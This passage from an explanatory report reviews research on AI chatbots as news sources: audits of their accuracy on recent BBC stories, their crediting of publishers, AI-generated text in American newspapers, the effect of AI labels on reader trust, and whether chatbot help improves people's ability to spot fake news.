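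The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Among the answers the BBC rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be due to chance. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance, because the BBC rated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. It also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants for the second round, which probably made the test harder for them. But the organisers chose the shared questions further in advance, so fewer concerned breaking news, which is difficult for assistants.

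### Newer chatbots on the day's news

The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Companies have since replaced most of the models it tested. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models over two weeks in February 2026.

Each day the researchers collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, an AI model, turned them into multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or the wording of a quotation. Six chatbots with web search then answered the same 2,100 questions, usually within 24 hours of the articles' publication. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

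These scores are impressive for events only hours old, but the multiple-choice format raises them because the right answer is among the options. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without the options. Average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, and even the two strongest chatbots on that test lost 11 and 13 points. People who ask about the news don't supply five possible answers, so the lower figures are closer to ordinary use.

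Over 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found the wrong page or nothing useful. When it found the right page, it nearly always gave the right answer. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. A chatbot that used the English figure was marked wrong, even though it had reported its source correctly. Some of the counted errors were therefore disagreements between sources, and another 9% were correct answers in a format that the scoring software couldn't read.

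All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. When answering questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap comes from the subjects BBC Hindi covers, such as local news and education, on which chatbots do worse in every language.

The most worrying result is that chatbots did much worse on questions that contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed a fact in some questions, as someone misremembering a story might. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored only 19–70% on these, and the most susceptible one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. People who have just heard a rumour are likely to ask questions that assume it is true.

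The BBC is also easy to find online, so results for smaller outlets would probably be worse. Because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, its lead of less than a point over Grok is not evidence that it performs better.

The two audits can't be combined into a rate of improvement, because the broadcasters judged whole answers and the later researchers judged single facts. But the BBC's two rounds both point towards fewer problems, and Suzgun and colleagues note that the best systems scored only about 60% on a similar test in 2022. The 2026 scores may understate how well the newest chatbots perform. It is much less clear that better models will solve the problem of false assumptions in the question.

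Neither audit covered AI search summaries, which 57% of people in the nine-country survey had seen in the past week. The broadcasters considered including Google's AI Overviews, but Google often didn't show one for their questions. According to Aspen Digital, a court in Munich has ruled that Google is directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews.

### Whether answers lead back to the publisher

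About 44% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the source, which they can do only if the answer links to it. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026, with web search turned on. Only 52% of the answers linked to any Canadian news site, and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini named a Canadian source in 2% of its answers, and ChatGPT did so in 54%.

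When the researchers asked for sources, the share of answers that named one rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude), so the chatbots could evidently credit sources but usually didn't unless asked. The researchers also judged that between 54% (ChatGPT) and 81% (Gemini) of answers covered enough of the original reporting to reduce a reader's need to visit the site.

That last judgement is the weakest part of the audit because it doesn't measure what readers do. AI also helped to rate the answers. The main tool was Claude, one of the four chatbots being tested, though Bridgman and Owen reviewed the work. They sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), and the public apps may display links differently.

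Publishers' decisions affect which sites chatbots cite. In the February test, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did and GPT-5 almost never did. The BBC tells AI companies not to collect its articles, and Suzgun and colleagues suspect that Grok's developer follows this instruction less strictly than other developers. The other chatbots still answered most questions correctly by using other sites. Blocking a chatbot may therefore keep a publisher's text out of the answer without stopping the chatbot from reporting the same story.

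### AI text in American newspapers

In Thurman and colleagues' survey, 10% of the journalists said they wrote first drafts with AI at least once a month. Jenna Russell and other researchers examined published articles instead for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They used Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between June and September 2025.

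Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles. It classed 5.2% as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish.

Only about 4% of the writers had a flagged article, so a small number of people or automated feeds probably produce much of the AI text. A survey of journalists could easily miss this.

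The estimate depends on how often the detector flags human writing by mistake, and these mistakes distort low estimates much more than high ones. Suppose a detector catches all AI text but also flags 1% of human-written articles. If 85 out of 1,000 articles contain AI text, it flags those 85 and about nine others, which gives a fairly accurate estimate of 9.4%. If only two out of 1,000 contain AI text, it flags those two and about ten others, which gives an estimate of 1.2%, six times the true share.

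Pangram seems to do far better than that. Its maker gives an error rate of about 0.001% for news, and an independent study found 0.08%. The researchers also tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five (0.10%). At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be mistakes, which barely affects the 9.1%.

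The lowest figures are less reliable. Pangram flagged 0.71% of ordinary articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. An error rate of 0.10% would account for one in seven of those. That estimate is based on only five errors, so the true rate could be as high as 0.23%, which would account for about a third. Even that rate can't explain the rise in flagged opinion pieces at the same papers, from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Guest contributors were much more likely than staff columnists to have written the flagged opinion pieces.

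A detector's accuracy on opinion pieces in famous newspapers may also not carry over to local weather reports, whose stock phrases could look more like AI. The researchers ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. Its label matched Pangram's for 98% of the articles Pangram had labeled human, but for only 78% of those Pangram had labeled AI. If that sample is typical, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of all the articles, which is close to Pangram's share, but some of the flagged articles would be different. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the label on any one article. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so the independent tests matter.

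Newspapers rarely told readers when they used AI. The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI and two banned it. In the nine-country survey, 24% of people had seen a label saying that AI had helped make news content, but such labels may be a poor measure of how much AI text people read.

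The researchers also looked for invented claims in 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human. They found at least one in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the others. The AI articles may have come from smaller papers with fewer editors, so AI may not be the only cause of the gap. But if editors reviewed those articles, they missed many invented claims, which supports newsroom managers' doubts that human review could keep up.

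### What a label does to trust

The nine-country survey found a comfort gap of 55 percentage points for news made entirely by AI. To test reactions to actual articles, researchers show the same text to randomly chosen groups and tell only some of them that AI wrote it, so any difference between the groups comes from the label.

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon gave each of 1,483 Americans one of three AI-written stories to read, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation into Hunter Biden. The stories appeared under the name of an invented outlet. Some people saw a note saying that AI had generated the article, some saw a list of its sources, some saw both and some saw neither.

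On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their trust in the outlet at an average of 5.9 without the AI label and 5.5 with it. The effect is small, since individual ratings typically differed from the average by more than two points. The label made no clear difference to how accurate or fair people thought the article was. They seem to have thought less of an organisation that used AI, even when they found nothing wrong with its work.

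The drop was largest among people who trusted news most to begin with and among those who knew most about how journalists work. The label didn't raise trust among people who distrust journalists, though Toff and Simon had expected that such people might prefer a machine. When the article also listed its sources, most of the label's effect disappeared.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, labeling headlines "AI-generated" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label. The AI label had this effect whether the headlines were true or false, and whether humans or AI had written them. Without labels, participants rated AI-written headlines as slightly more accurate than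 human-written ones, so the quality of the writing doesn't explain the label's effect.

The second experiment helped to explain the reaction. The label lowered ratings only when participants got no explanation of "AI-generated" or learned that it meant AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It did not lower ratings when they learned that AI had improved the style or written a first draft. People who see the label without an explanation apparently assume that AI did all the work.

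This suggests that publishers should explain more, but a newer experiment suggests the opposite. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared a one-line label, a detailed label and no label. Only the detailed label reduced trust and willingness to subscribe, even though it said a human had reviewed the article. Both labels made readers more likely to check the sources.

The conflict may come from the wording. For lightly edited articles, the one-line label mentioned "an extra layer to the editing process", while the detailed one listed help with structure, language and fact-checking, so it was not only longer but also described more AI involvement. The experiment also had only 40 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect of one-line labels as small as those in the two larger studies.

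People in these experiments reacted much more mildly than the comfort gap might suggest. Comfort and trust aren't the same thing, but people who dislike the idea of AI-made news may still rate a labelled article almost as highly as an unlabelled one. However, all of the experiments used invented outlets or headlines with no source. A label could matter more or less on a newspaper that readers have paid for over many years.

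### The bind for publishers

In Toff and Simon's experiment, more than 80% of participants said news organisations should tell readers when they use AI, including 84% of those who had just seen a label. About two-thirds of the participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred the detailed label, the one that reduced trust in the outlet and subscriptions to it. UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, cites a survey in which 92% of people wanted proof that humans had checked AI material.

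A publisher that gives readers the AI label they ask for therefore risks losing a little trust, while a competitor that doesn't disclose its AI use avoids that risk. This may help explain why so few of the flagged American articles disclosed AI use. The lost trust may also come from the readers a publisher most wants to keep, since people who already trust the news reacted most strongly.

Publishers that don't label AI-written articles also take a risk, because readers may find out later. None of these experiments measured how that would affect trust. Researchers could show people an unlabeled article, reveal a week later that AI had written it, and compare their trust in the outlet with that of people who had known from the start. If the late discovery lowers trust much more, labels would be worthwhile even for a publisher that cares only about its reputation.

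Listing sources is the most promising remedy so far, since it worked in a fairly large experiment and is useful to readers anyway. Researchers disagree about whether better wording of the disclosure helps. UVA Darden reports that the loss of trust stays the same however an organisation presents it, which is hard to reconcile with Altay and Gilardi's results. A newspaper could help settle this by showing different labels to randomly chosen readers and tracking how many cancel their subscriptions.

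Labels may also protect readers less than their supporters hope. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans who read arguments about public policies. The arguments shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the label, but it didn't make the arguments any less persuasive. The experiment used policy messages, so the result may not fully apply to news reports.

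### Relying on a chatbot to spot fakes

A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied whether such help teaches people to judge for themselves. At the MIT Media Lab, they followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four captioned news pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

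Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. This is close to a best case, because the researchers had tested the chatbot beforehand and removed the six items it got wrong. A chatbot that makes mistakes would mislead some of the people who follow its advice.

Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. Participants became worse at recognising fakes, while their judgement of real items hardly changed. At the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, the decline was only 6.8 points and could have been chance. The study therefore offers little evidence of lasting harm, and no sign that people were learning.

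MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* goes further, saying that AI "can make us worse at detecting fake news" and comparing this to the effect of GPS on navigation. The study's design can't support that claim because there was no comparison group that judged the same items without ever using the chatbot. Participants may have grown bored by the third session, or the later fakes may have been harder. Of the 105 people who signed up, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks, and the rest may not be typical.

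An older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), did have a control group. Researchers showed some participants an AI's verdicts on political headlines. The AI correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true from false, whereas human fact-checks did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that the AI had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false ones when it was unsure. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but a confident error could still mislead people in the same way.

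How a chatbot helps may matter as much as whether it is right. In the MIT study, participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they got any help, while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. Rani and colleagues looked at about 20 such habits, so one or two could seem important by chance. People who reason carefully may also prompt a chatbot to ask more questions. A fair test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that supplies answers, then test both groups without it a month later.
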